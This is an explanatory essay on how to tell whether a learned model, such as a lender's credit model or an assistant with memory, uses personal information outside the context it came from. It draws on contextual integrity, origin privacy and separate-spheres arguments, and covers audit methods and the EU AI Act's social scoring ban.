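# Checking whether a learned model uses personal information from the wrong context

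## What the question asks and the terms it needs

People give personal information to particular organizations for particular purposes. They tell a doctor their symptoms, give a bank their income, and hand a pharmacist a prescription. A learned model, which is a program whose rules a computer has fitted to past examples instead of a programmer writing them by hand, can take information given in one setting and use it for a decision that belongs to another. This is hard to detect because the information may arrive in a form that nobody would recognize, and the output is often just a number or a yes or no. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "use privacy" for the norms that govern what an organization does with information.

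### The Target case

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), in the New York Times Magazine, describes the best-known example. The American retailer Target wanted to identify pregnant customers early enough to win their business before other shops knew about the baby. It recorded each shopper's purchases under an identification number, and it ran a baby-shower registry where women had volunteered their due dates. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, studied how these women's shopping changed as their due dates approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate a due date. He applied the score to every regular female shopper in the national database and got a list of tens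 of thousands of women who were probably pregnant. The marketing department tested baby advertisements on a sample of them. Some reacted badly, so the department began placing lawn mowers and wineglasses next to the diapers to make the selection look random.

The best-known part of the story is less well supported. A man near Minneapolis supposedly complained that Target was sending crib coupons to his daughter, who was still in high school, and later apologized because she turned out to be due in August. Duhigg heard this from an employee who took part in the conversation. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to identify them. In *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, Piatetsky (2014) reports that Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to present the work at a conference in 2010, confirms the prediction project but thinks it unlikely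 that the model exposed the teenager, since a mailing full of unrelated offers should not have alarmed a father. Duhigg does not say when Target began mixing in unrelated offers, so this argument is suggestive at most. Malkin (2023), in *Contextual Integrity, Explained*, adds that the prediction came before the woman herself knew she was pregnant, which Duhigg's article does not claim.

The case matters even if the anecdote is false, because the prediction project itself is not in doubt. Most of the women on Pole's list had never told Target that they were pregnant. The store chose their advertisements based on what their purchases of lotion and vitamins implied. Datta and colleagues add that the privacy concern would persist even if Target had never drawn the inference explicitly. A model that chose advertisements directly from purchases, without a pregnancy score, could treat the same women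 in the same way.

### A lender with pharmacy data

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on loan applications, and the model's inputs include each applicant's pharmacy purchases. Z stands for the protected information, the fact on which the decision should not depend. Here Z is whether the applicant has a chronic illness, specifically diabetes.

Lenders have reason to want such data. In *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions*, Lee, Yang and Anderson (2024) worked with a conglomerate in Asia that owns a supermarket chain and a credit card issuer, and matched loyalty-card purchases to card repayments for 30,089 people. People who bought cigarettes or energy drinks were more likely to miss payments, while those who bought fresh milk or vinegar dressings were more likely to pay on time. For people without a credit score, adding the grocery data raised predictive accuracy by 3.11 to 7.66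 percentage points, measured as the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The study only simulated approval decisions, and Lee and colleagues note that banking and retail are typically separate in the United States. *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?* describes a similar merger of loyalty-card and repayment data in Peru. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) warns that complex models of this type may contain variables that predict repayment but have "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness".

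Pole set out to detect pregnancy, but a lender's model can come to use signs of diabetes even if no one at the company has thought about health. A long illness can cut a person's earnings and raise their expenses, so signs of it may well help predict missed payments, and training that rewards accurate prediction will tend to make the model use them.

### What belongs where

Explaining what would be wrong with this requires an account of where health information belongs. The most widely used account is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) holds that privacy is intact when information flows according to the legitimate norms of its context. A context is a social setting, such as health care or banking, with its own roles, activities and purposes. Under this account, a patient can tell a doctor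 about their diabetes, and the doctor can tell the pharmacist, without any loss of privacy. Malkin observes that people readily show an accountant their financial records but would find it odd if the accountant asked for a list of their medications.

A norm in this theory has five parameters. Three are the people involved: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender and the recipient. The theory identifies them by role, so the same person can be a patient in one exchange and a loan applicant in another. The fourth parameter, the information type, is the subject matter, such as diagnoses or salaries. The fifth, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information moves. Consent is a familiar example. Nissenbaum also lists confidentiality, legal compulsion, reciprocity and sale, and a judge's warrant is another such condition. The table applies the five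 parameters to the lender example.

| Parameter | At the pharmacy | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | The customer, as a patient | The same person, as a loan applicant |
| Sender | The customer or the prescribing doctor | The pharmacy or a data broker |
| Recipient | The pharmacist | The lender |
| Information type | Medicines and supplies bought | The same purchases, and the illness they point to |
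| Transmission principle | In confidence, to fill a prescription | Sale, or a consent clause in the loan form |

Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters. "The pharmacy shares purchase data" names no recipient or condition, so two reasonable people could read it differently and reach opposite verdicts. Once the parameters are specified, an evaluator compares the flow with the norms. In Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, the comparison has three possible outcomes: the flow conforms, it breaches a norm, or no norm covers it. A breach is only a presumptive violation, and people dispute what the norms are.

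The five parameters describe how information moves, but a loan decision uses it. In the conglomerate that Lee and colleagues studied, one owner held both the grocery records and the card accounts, so the data could reach a credit decision without leaving the group. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use, and she is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory may need one. Malkin gets much the same result from roles, since a company that receives information as a pharmacist and acts on it as a lender is no longer acting in the role in which it received the information. On either account, use is out of context when a decision in one context depends on information whose norms confine it to another.

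### How the illness can reach the decision

In the simplest case, the applicant's record lists the illness explicitly, in a column for diagnoses or prescriptions that the model takes as input. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs can spot the column and delete it.

A model can still infer the deleted information from other fields. Monthly purchases of glucose test strips and lancets, for example, strongly suggest that an applicant has diabetes. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that many features, each only slightly correlated with a sensitive fact, can together predict it with high accuracy. The prediction can be wrong. Some of the women on Pole's list were not pregnant, and some people buy test strips for a parent. But even a mistaken inference about someone's health brings health into the loan decision.

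The newest route is text in an assistant's memory. Many chatbots now store facts about a user and put them into later conversations. Suppose someone asks an assistant in March about adjusting an insulin dose, and it saves a note. When the same assistant helps with or assesses a loan application in June, that note is part of its input. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurance case. A cancer survivor, who has a right under national law not to declare the old diagnosis, tells a chatbot about their fear of the cancer returning. Later the survivor asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers never mention cancer, but they do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The diagnosis affected the decision through both the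 chatbot's memory and the software's inference, so a check of either system alone could easily miss it.

KC and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory from memorization, in which a model stores passages of its training data in its parameters. A user can usually open a memory feature and delete an entry, but nobody can delete a memorized passage from the parameters that way. Separate methods test whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is a different question from whether a decision about that person uses the wrong information.

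### Models, features and populations

A feature is one measured characteristic of a person, such as income or the number of test strips bought last year. A person's features form a list, X. A model is a function f that turns this list into an output, f(X), which for the lender is approval or refusal. The population distribution describes the people the model applies to. *Classification* suggests picturing it as a fixed table with a row for each combination of features and a weight for how common that combination is. The weights add up to 1.

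The population needs to be stated because what a feature reveals depends on it. Take 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have diabetes. Suppose that 80 of the diabetic applicants and 9 of the other 900 buy test strips. Then 80 of the 89 buyers, or 90 percent, are diabetic, and a purchase of test strips is strong evidence of diabetes. Now suppose that glucose tracking becomes a fitness trend and 270 of the 900 applicants without diabetes buy strips. Only 80 of the 350 buyers, or 23 percent, are now diabetic. The lender has not changed the model, and f returns the same answer for the same list as before, but the association between the purchase and the illness, meaning how well one predicts the other, has changed. A finding that a model relies on a sign of illness therefore holds for a stated population, and an auditor who tests on unrepresentative data may wrongly find such reliance or miss it.

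### What an auditor can see

An auditor with the least access has only records of who applied, what their features were, and what the lender decided. The auditor can use these records to check whether the lender refused diabetic applicants more often than others, but cannot test a case that never occurred.

Black-box access lets an auditor query the model, for example by submitting an application, changing one entry, submitting it again and comparing the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes as its parameters and intermediate computations. The same paper uses "outside-the-box" access for surrounding material such as code, documentation, data and internal test results. The level of access depends largely on who the auditor is. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in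 the Wild* (2026), external researchers often have to rely on queries while a company's own teams may see everything, though some developers publish details of their models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the model, because queries yield evidence about how the actual system behaves. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. The two positions are compatible, and an example adapted from Datta and colleagues, who describe a retailer rather than a lender, shows why an auditor might want more than the minimum. Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants whose purchases point to diabetes, and also refuses enough healthy applicants who would never have taken up the loan to make the two groups'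 refusal rates equal. The records then show no disparity. Queries will reveal that certain purchases affect the decision, but it takes more work to establish that they do so as a sign of illness. An auditor who can read the program may find the step that identifies diabetics and feeds the result into the decision, which is roughly what Datta and colleagues define as proxy use.

At every level, the auditor needs some data showing who has diabetes to measure whether anything in the model tracks it. Datta and colleagues assume that the test data include this information. If a lender has never asked about health, and perhaps should not, somebody has to get the information from elsewhere.

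### The three questions

A check on the lender's model has to answer these:

1. Is the information present? That is, can someone work out Z from what the model receives or computes?
2. Does it affect the decision? If the signs of illness changed and everything else stayed fixed, would the output change?
3. Is that effect inappropriate?

Presence and effect are empirical questions that measurement can answer approximately, given suitable data and access. Information can be present without having an effect. For example, a lender might hold a full pharmacy history, from which any competent analyst could infer diabetes, but use only the applicant's total monthly spending. If that total is unrelated to the illness, the information about diabetes is present but has no effect on the decision. Datta and colleagues consider this acceptable. In their view, nobody can guarantee that a company with rich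 data is unable to infer a sensitive fact, so they ask only that its systems "simulate ignorance" of the fact when making decisions.

Whether an effect is inappropriate is a normative question that measurement can't settle. Suppose diabetes has forced a loan applicant to work part-time. The applicant's income now carries some information about the illness and affects the lender's decision, yet few people would forbid lenders to consider income. Datta and colleagues allow an exception for proxies that are directly relevant to creditworthiness, such as income and expenses. Their method finds the suspect computation, and a "normative judgment oracle", their placeholder for human experts, then decides whether the use is acceptable.

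The division of labor is not strict, because someone must choose Z before the measuring can start. An auditor tests the lender's model for diabetes rather than left-handedness because someone has already judged that health should stay out of loan decisions.

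## When a use of personal information is out of context

Contextual integrity applies to the movement of information, but a lender's model may not move any information if it uses purchase records the lender already holds. If the norms of health care forbid only passing on a diagnosis, a model that infers a diagnosis from those records doesn't break them. Covering this case requires a rule for inferred facts and a rule for how people use facts they already have.

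### Inferred information

Nissenbaum pictures data as a food chain, with inferred facts above the data they come from. For example, a pregnancy sits above the lotion and vitamin purchases it is inferred from. Companies commonly argue that if they lawfully hold the purchase data, they may infer what they like from it, which leaves the pregnancy under the loose norms for toiletries. The common-sense view is that the norms for pregnancy should extend down to the vitamins. Nissenbaum accepts neither as a general rule. She treats whether it is acceptable to pass on or use an inferred fact as a separate question from whether the inference is mathematically sound. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook may not get around them by inferring it from the user's friends.

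She uses the analogy of a fertilizer bomb. Making one is wrong even if each ingredient is harmless, and that judgment can justify limits on the ingredients. In 2011, for example, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register. By the same reasoning, in the lender's case, the norms for diagnoses also cover a diagnosis inferred from purchases of test strips, and those purchases may deserve limits of their own.

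This extension works only for facts that people can name. Norms apply to facts like a pregnancy or a salary, but a mouse click or a GPS coordinate means nothing until someone interprets it. Nissenbaum calls such raw signals data primitives and concedes that the theory's norms don't cover them. She also observes that machine learning can sort people for different treatment without using any recognizable concept, but sets the matter aside as speculative. That was reasonable in 2019, but her description now fits many neural networks. An auditor can get around part of the problem by naming the fact to test for. For example, an auditor who chooses diabetes as Z can test whether decisions track diabetes even if nothing inside the model carries that label.

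### Source as well as topic

Nissenbaum mentions a project to add "origin" to the theory, for a world in which people can no longer tell how to protect information from its type. *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (Benthall, 2018) develops this idea as origin privacy. The origin of a piece of information is the history of processes that produced and delivered it, as distinct from its topic. American health law defines psychotherapy notes largely by origin, as notes that a mental health professional makes of a counseling session and keeps apart from the medical record. A neighbor's notes recording the same facts about the patient's marriage would not qualify.

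Benthall uses a classroom example to show why the difference matters. Alice, a teacher, privately tells each student their rank on a test. Eve learns that she came first, so she knows that Bob came second at best. Eve never saw Alice's message to Bob, and it didn't affect the message she received. But both messages depend on the same test results, so one reveals something about the other. People use "information flow" to mean both a causal path, where one thing produces another, and an association, where observing one thing lets someone infer another. A rule about topic has to deal with associations as well as the causal paths that a rule about origin restricts.

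Benthall states the causal restriction using a standard idea from computer security called noninterference. Let S_H be a system's restricted inputs, S_L its unrestricted inputs, and A_L the outputs that outsiders can see. The system is secure if

A_L ⊥ S_H | S_L

which means that A_L is independent of S_H given S_L. Once an observer knows the unrestricted inputs, the restricted ones do not help to predict the output. For the lender, S_H is the pharmacy record, S_L is the rest of the application, and A_L is the decision.

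A lender that drops the pharmacy data and decides on income alone satisfies this condition. Suppose, though, that 40 of 100 diabetic applicants and 180 of the 900 others fall below the income threshold. The lender then refuses 40 percent of the diabetic applicants and 20 percent of the rest. Its system contains no pharmacy records and complies with a restriction on origin, but its decisions are still associated with the illness. Better engineering cannot always remove such associations. Benthall reproduces a known result that a designer cannot, in general, guarantee that a system's outputs reveal nothing sensitive, because what observers can infer depends on what else they know.

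Origin is usually easier to audit than topic, since an organization can record where each input came from. But a rule about origin alone would let a lender infer the diagnosis from unrestricted sources, and a strict ban on everything associated with the topic would prevent the lender from using income. An auditor therefore has reason to check both origin and topic and to report the results separately.

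### Purpose

A company can also change how it uses information while the information's topic and origin stay the same. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) argue in *CA-CI* that the five parameters leave purpose implicit. An evaluator can write a purpose into the transmission principle, as in "only to fill a prescription", but does not have to. This omission did little harm when Nissenbaum framed the theory, because people could usually tell the purpose from the context.

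Roemmich and colleagues describe an office assistant that summarizes meetings and drafts emails. The company keeps the resulting logs and numerical representations for security monitoring. Later, the people who do that monitoring use the same data to infer employees' skills and productivity. The data subjects and recipients are the same as before, and neither the information type nor the transmission principle has obviously changed, so an evaluator could enter the same values for all five parameters in both cases. Roemmich and colleagues therefore make purpose a sixth parameter that every description must specify.

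In a conference talk on the same framework, Roemmich and colleagues discuss customer ratings at Foodinho, a delivery company. They say that using a rating to evaluate the delivery service fits the purposes of a marketplace, but that the fit is ambiguous when the company uses the same rating to evaluate the worker as an employee. Adding the parameter shows this change but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. For such cases, they propose also checking whether the practice leaves people the minimum conditions of a dignified life, based on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities.

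Naming a purpose also achieves little if the company can define it as broadly as it likes. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, quotes AT&T asking for permission to describe its use of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". A lender could write "risk assessment" and cover any data it buys. Roemmich and colleagues would compare the declared purpose with the purpose of the context, which requires agreement on what the context is for.

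### The argument against the lender's model

With these extensions, the case against the lender runs as follows:

1. Health care and lending are different contexts, and each has legitimate norms for personal information.
2. The norms of health care confine information about illness to care and a few related purposes, and they cover inference and use as well as transfer.
3. The usefulness of this information for predicting repayment does not lift the restriction.
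4. A loan decision that depends on an applicant's diabetes is therefore wrong, even if the model is right about both the diabetes and the risk.

The conclusion is presumptive, since a breach of a norm can turn out to be justified. But critics can also attack the premises.

### Missing norms and overlapping contexts

Nobody had a settled expectation about judging borrowers by their choice of salad dressing before someone tried it. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) accept in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that some flows of information have no governing norm, so it can be indeterminate whether they are appropriate.

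Nissenbaum has a three-layer test for such cases. An evaluator considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the functions, purposes and values of the context. She first used the test to compare a new practice with an established one, and later concluded that it can also work when there is no established practice to compare. The test also applies to existing norms. Nissenbaum gives these the benefit of the doubt because they may embody a settled compromise, but she admits that critics may see them as only the preferences of powerful people.

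The layer about purposes is the most distinctive. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. A customer who learns that buying test strips counts against a loan application has a reason to buy fewer of them, and a lender's accuracy figures would not show that effect. The same layer can also weigh against a patient's wishes. Nissenbaum allows that doctors may pass information to public health officials over a patient's objection, because containing disease is one of the purposes of health care.

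This layer is also the hardest to apply, because people disagree about what a context is for. Nissenbaum describes purposes as the most important aspect of a context and often the most contentious. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, a progress note on a research project by Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), reports that more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

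It can also be hard to tell where one context ends and another begins. In her 2015 article, Nissenbaum distinguishes four meanings of "context" in American policy debates: a technical platform, a business model, an industry, and a social domain such as health care. She defends the last. If a business model could define a context, the Asian conglomerate that owns both a supermarket chain and a card issuer could declare the two a single context and set its own norms. Treating contexts as social domains prevents this, but some situations, such as a clinic that an employer runs for its staff, do belong to two domains.

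In a survey of computer science papers included in Benthall's dissertation, Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum conclude that the theory needs a better account of systems that span several contexts and of cases where those contexts' norms conflict. The three-layer test can still help, but the evaluator has to weigh one context's purposes against another's, and there is no common scale for doing so.

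### Predictive information and relevance

A lender can accept this account of norms and still object that whatever predicts repayment is relevant to lending, because lending exists to supply credit to people who will repay it. On this view, the model's use of the information fits the norms of lending, and a lender that ignored the information would be doing its job badly.

One reply is that predictive accuracy is weak evidence of relevance. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that developers often take whatever data is easy to get, fit a complicated human trait to it, and treat a high score as proof that the inference is meaningful. They call this conceptual overfitting. One of their examples is a model that predicts from facial structure whether someone is a Democrat or a Republican, with 72 percent accuracy. Nobody can say whether 72 percent is enough, and the cut-offs are also arbitrary. If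 a model gives someone an 80 percent probability, that person gets the label when the developer sets the cut-off at 79 percent but not when it is 81. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) adds that when developers treat every task as a generic prediction problem, they can avoid engaging with the particulars of the context.

Requiring an explanation for why personal information predicts an outcome works well against the often-cited link between creditworthiness and buying premium birdseed. It is much less effective against using diabetes to predict loan repayment, because it is easy to explain why a long illness might make a loan harder to repay.

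Another reply is that even if the information is relevant to lending, using it also affects other contexts. If lenders' use of pharmacy purchases makes people less willing to buy what they need, credit scoring improves but health care suffers. The strength of this reply depends on how many people would change their behavior, which is an empirical question. The reply would fail for a use so well hidden that nobody reacted to it, unless secrecy is objectionable for some other reason.

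### Separate spheres

The political philosopher Michael Walzer gives a reason that does not depend on how patients react. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that different social goods should be distributed on different grounds. Medical care should go to people according to need, for instance, and wealth should not buy political office. Injustice arises when people's position in one sphere decides what they get in the others. Roemmich and colleagues trace contextual integrity's respect for separate domains to this view.

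Van den Hoven (1999), in *Privacy or Informational Injustice?*, applied this idea to personal information. On this account, some of what people call privacy complaints are about information from one sphere counting against someone in another. For example, having diabetes is a good reason to give someone insulin but not to refuse them a mortgage. An applicant who talks openly about having diabetes can object to the refusal just as validly as one who hides it, so the complaint has little to do with secrecy.

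Trappenburg (2025), in *Defending the Medical Sphere*, argues that agencies find it harder to abuse their power when they look at citizens from the angle of one sphere at a time. Harms can also accumulate across spheres. A lender, a landlord, an employer and an insurer may each have a sound statistical reason to avoid people with a certain diagnosis. If all of them act on it, the person loses credit, housing, work and insurance together, and making any of the four decisions more accurate does not help.

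The argument has a gap. If the proper ground for credit is the ability to repay, and diabetes affects that ability, the lender can say that it is applying the ground that belongs to its own sphere. A defender of separate spheres has to add that lenders should judge this ability from people's income, debts and past payments. That view is plausible, and it fits the exception that Datta and colleagues make for income and expenses, but it is an extra premise that the separation of spheres does not establish.

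### Who pays when a lender ignores the information

When a lender ignores predictive information, other borrowers may pay more. Suppose that a pool contains 100 diabetic borrowers, 8 percent of whom default, and 900 others, 4 percent of whom default, and that everyone borrows the same amount. The average default rate is 4.4 percent. If the lender charges everyone for the average risk, the 900 pay for 0.4 percentage points more risk than their own, and the 100 pay for 3.6 points less. Some of the 900 may then move to a competitor that uses the information, which raises the average default rate among those who remain.

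The first layer of Nissenbaum's test requires an evaluator to count these losses. A defender can answer that a small charge spread over many people is fair if it keeps illness out of lending decisions, and that the threat from competitors is a reason to bind all lenders to the same rule. Both answers depend on the size of the losses. If half the borrowers in this example were diabetic, the average risk would be 6 percent, and the other borrowers would be paying for 2 extra percentage points of risk. The test specifies which considerations to weigh but not how much weight each should get, so two careful people can apply it to the same lender and disagree.

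### Credit records and car insurance

Many American car insurers set prices partly from credit records, because these help to predict claims. The information comes from lending and affects a decision about driving. Whether that is out of context depends first on which norm applies. Insurers have done this for decades, which could be a reason to give the practice the benefit of the doubt. That reason is weak if the practice has lasted because drivers do not know about it or have no alternative.

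The three-layer test gives a mixed result. Drivers with good credit pay lower premiums, while careful drivers with poor credit pay higher ones. This can be unfair if a driver missed payments because of an illness or a lost job and then has to pay more for insurance as well. The deterrence argument is much weaker than for health care, because fear of a higher premium gives people a reason to pay their bills on time, which doesn't harm lending.

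Whether using credit records to set car insurance premiums is out of context then depends on the purpose of the insurance. Credit records serve the purpose of charging each driver for the claims they are likely to make. They are poorly suited to spreading the cost of accidents while rewarding careful driving, since paying off a credit card does not make anyone a better driver. Even an auditor who measured exactly how much a credit record changes a premium could not reach a verdict until somebody chose between these purposes.

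### An assistant that remembers an illness

Suppose the user who asked an assistant about insulin in March asks it for a running plan in June. The assistant recalls the diabetes and suggests checking blood sugar before long runs. This use looks appropriate, because exercise can cause dangerously low blood sugar in people who take insulin, and leaving the advice out could do harm. The advice also goes only to the user and serves the same purpose as the original question. A simple rule against crossing contexts would still flag it, because the information came from a medical conversation and the user is now asking about fitness.

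A change in recipient or purpose can make an appropriate use of a memory inappropriate, even when the memory's topic and origin stay the same. If the user asks for a plan to post in the company running group, an answer that mentions insulin would disclose the illness to colleagues. If the assistant uses the illness to choose which paid products to recommend, the recipient stays the same but the purpose changes.

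KC and colleagues call the problem with such memories contextual migration. They want systems to store a memory's contextual limits along with its content, instead of retrieving whatever is closest in meaning to the new request. The running plans support this, because diabetes is closely related to exercise in every case, so a system that relies on closeness of meaning would recall it for both the private plan and the public post.

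### Where an auditor gets the norms

Before testing a model, an auditor needs a statement of which uses are acceptable. Auditors commonly use a vignette survey, which describes many slightly different situations and asks people to rate each one. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) describes the template behind a 2016 survey by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum. Every vignette had the same sentence structure, with slots for the type of information, the actor who collects it, and the use. The number of vignettes grows quickly as slots are added. Five types, four actors and six uses make 120 vignettes, and adding three senders and four kinds of data subject makes 1,440. Martin and Nissenbaum kept to three slots to make the vignettes easier to read, and acknowledged that a full application of the theory would need all five parameters.

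The design isolates one factor at a time. If people accept a pharmacist's use of purchase records to warn about drug interactions but reject a lender's use of the same records to set an interest rate, the type of information cannot explain the difference. Nissenbaum reports that two large studies of this kind found that all five parameters affected people's judgments.

In a survey of privacy norms, the sample matters as much as the design. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who built a form-filling assistant, had eight annotators rate whether information flows were appropriate, to capture expectations across the population. Eight is very few for that aim. If the public were evenly divided about a flow, at least six of eight randomly chosen people would still agree 29 percent of the time, so an auditor could easily mistake a contested practice for a settled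 norm.

Even a large survey measures preferences, which don't by themselves establish a norm. For example, many patients might object to doctors reporting an infectious disease, even though such reporting serves the purposes of health care. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu therefore treat surveys as a starting point for further investigation.

Statutes are public and often precise, but they can be looser or stricter than norms. For example, it may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train, yet the stranger may reasonably feel wronged. According to *the danger of contextual integrity*, American state privacy law also still relies largely on notice and choice, under which a company discloses its practices and people accept or decline. Such laws mostly set out a procedure, so they give little guidance on which personal information is appropriate to use in a loan decision.

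Expert panels can consider purposes and side effects that survey respondents don't have time for. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among researchers, government representatives and industry professionals. Such a panel could supply the human judgment that Datta and colleagues leave to their oracle, but the result depends on who sits on it. Patients and borrowers are not on that list and would have an obvious claim to be included.

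The easiest option is to ask a language model whether each use is appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn that the answers can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. They recommend asking in several wordings and accepting a label only if a majority of the answers, or some larger share, agree. This makes the labels more stable, but they can still be wrong. An auditor who uses one language model to label the norms and then tests another against those labels may learn only whether the two models agree.

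A test's result depends on the norms someone supplied, whatever their source. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a system for controlling what a language model can retrieve from a document store. The paper states explicitly that the system enforces the policy its operators supply, and that "correct" means correct according to that policy.

### How language-model studies apply the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also reviewed nine studies that use contextual integrity to evaluate or improve the privacy of language models. They compared each study with four basic tenets taken from Nissenbaum's 2019 article.

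| Tenet | What the studies did instead | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | Measured leaks of "sensitive" data, minimized data, or checked legal compliance | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to the norms of a social context | Used statutes, policies, general directives or collected preferences in place of norms | 0 of 9 |
| Five parameters define a flow | Two studies left parameters out | 7 of 9 |
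| The three-layer test assesses whether norms are legitimate | Left legitimacy aside or took it from laws and surveys | 0 of 9 |

The problem criticized under the first tenet directly affects results. If a study counts every disclosure of health data as a leak, an assistant will score badly for appropriately telling an ambulance crew about a patient's diabetes. The study by Cheng and colleagues met this tenet because it tested whether models could judge an information flow against the norms of its context.

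Part of the problem with norms was that most of the studies used "context" to mean the details of a particular task, such as planning a trip, rather than a social domain with its own roles and purposes. A norm for trip planning serves no purpose like curing disease, so there is little to evaluate it against. The complaint about substitutes for norms is harder to act on. If surveys, statutes and the judgments of a few annotators are all inadequate, the remaining option is a long process of public deliberation, which few research teams could carry out before publishing a benchmark.

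The nine studies did best on the five parameters, the easiest part of the theory to turn into a data format. None mentioned the three-layer test. That omission matters most for new practices, because a system that only compares flows with existing norms will reject beneficial new uses along with harmful ones.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu see some value in the nine studies, but they ask researchers who borrow only part of the theory to say so and to avoid claiming that a system preserves privacy as contextual integrity defines it. An audit of the lender is open to the same criticism. A test of whether diabetes changes the decision specifies only the type of information. To call the result an out-of-context use, the auditor also has to state where the information came from, who is using it, under what conditions and for what purpose, and who judged that use unacceptable.

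## Laws that depend on the context data came from

Legislators have already made some of these judgments. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans a few AI practices, including social scoring (Article 5(1)(c)). The social scoring ban applies to private companies as well as governments, and part of it depends on whether someone uses data outside the context it came from.

### The conditions of the social scoring ban

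The ban applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so both a lender and the firm that built its model could be liable.

For the ban to apply, a system must evaluate or classify people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behavior or on "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), a one-time rating based on data from a single setting would normally fall outside the ban. A rating based on a year of pharmacy purchases would probably be covered. Health counts as a personal characteristic, and "inferred" covers a diagnosis that a model works out from purchases of test strips. Lacking an internal category for diabetes would not exempt a lender's model, because social behavior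 includes how people pay debts and use services, and one of the Commission's examples mentions purchasing habits.

The resulting score must also lead to detrimental or unfavorable treatment. Detrimental treatment harms the person, while unfavorable treatment, such as an extra inspection, only has to be worse than what others get. The score can come from another organization, and a human can make the final decision, as long as the AI output plays "a sufficiently important role" in it. A system capable of causing such treatment can breach the ban before anyone has suffered from it.

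Finally, the treatment must meet at least one of two tests. Under limb (i), it takes place in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data "was originally generated or collected". Under limb (ii), it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's social behavior or its gravity.

Limb (ii) does not require a change of context. One of the Commission's examples is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents partly because they returned library books late. A lender using only its own payment records could breach this limb if it refused everyone who had ever paid a day late. The wording fits illness awkwardly. Diabetes is not behavior and has no gravity to weigh against a refusal, though a refusal could still be unjustified.

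### What counts as an unrelated context

The Commission's examples give the best indication of how it reads the ban.

| Data | Decision | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Spending records from a bank | Price or refusal of life insurance | Prohibited |
| Chronic illness, addiction and marital status, alongside age and education | State support for a jobseeker | Prohibited |
| Social habits and internet connections, alongside income and assets | Which tax returns to inspect | Prohibited |
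| Income, expenses and other financial circumstances | Credit | Permitted if the lender follows consumer protection law |
| Speeding recorded by a device in the car | Premium under a tariff based on such devices | Permitted if the increase is proportionate |
| Behavior in a refugee camp | Resettlement or employment | Permitted if officials follow migration law |

Limb (i) is worded as a comparison of two contexts, but the European Commission mostly asks whether the data is relevant, meaning whether it has an "apparent connection" to the purpose of the evaluation. The two tests can give different answers. A refugee camp and a workplace are different social contexts on any ordinary account, yet the Commission permits the use because it considers the data relevant.

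The jobseeker example suggests that predictive value alone does not make data relevant. A chronic illness can make it harder to find work, so health data might well improve the agency's predictions, but the Commission still sees no apparent connection. It gives no general test for a connection and leaves the matter to case-by-case assessment. A lender that uses pharmacy purchases looks closer to the labor agency than to the permitted credit scorer. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "unrelated" means.

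The ban also allows lawful evaluations with a specific purpose, particularly where another law specifies which data is relevant. Consumer lending has such a law, the Consumer Credit Directive. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the directive forbids lenders to assess creditworthiness using data from social networks or using special categories of data, the legal term for sensitive kinds such as health and religion. Member states had to apply it from November 20, 2026. The directive restricts the lender in the running example more directly than the social scoring ban does.

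### Proving a breach and getting access

The Act requires a causal link between the score and the treatment, but it is less clear what an investigator must show about the link between particular data and the score. In an inspection, the European Commission expects companies to demonstrate that they process "only data related to the social context in which the score is used". On that reading, an investigator would need to show only where the data came from and that it was among the inputs. A company could reply that data with no influence on the score cannot have led to anyone's unfavorable treatment. No court has decided between these readings, so a careful auditor would also test whether the data influenced the score.

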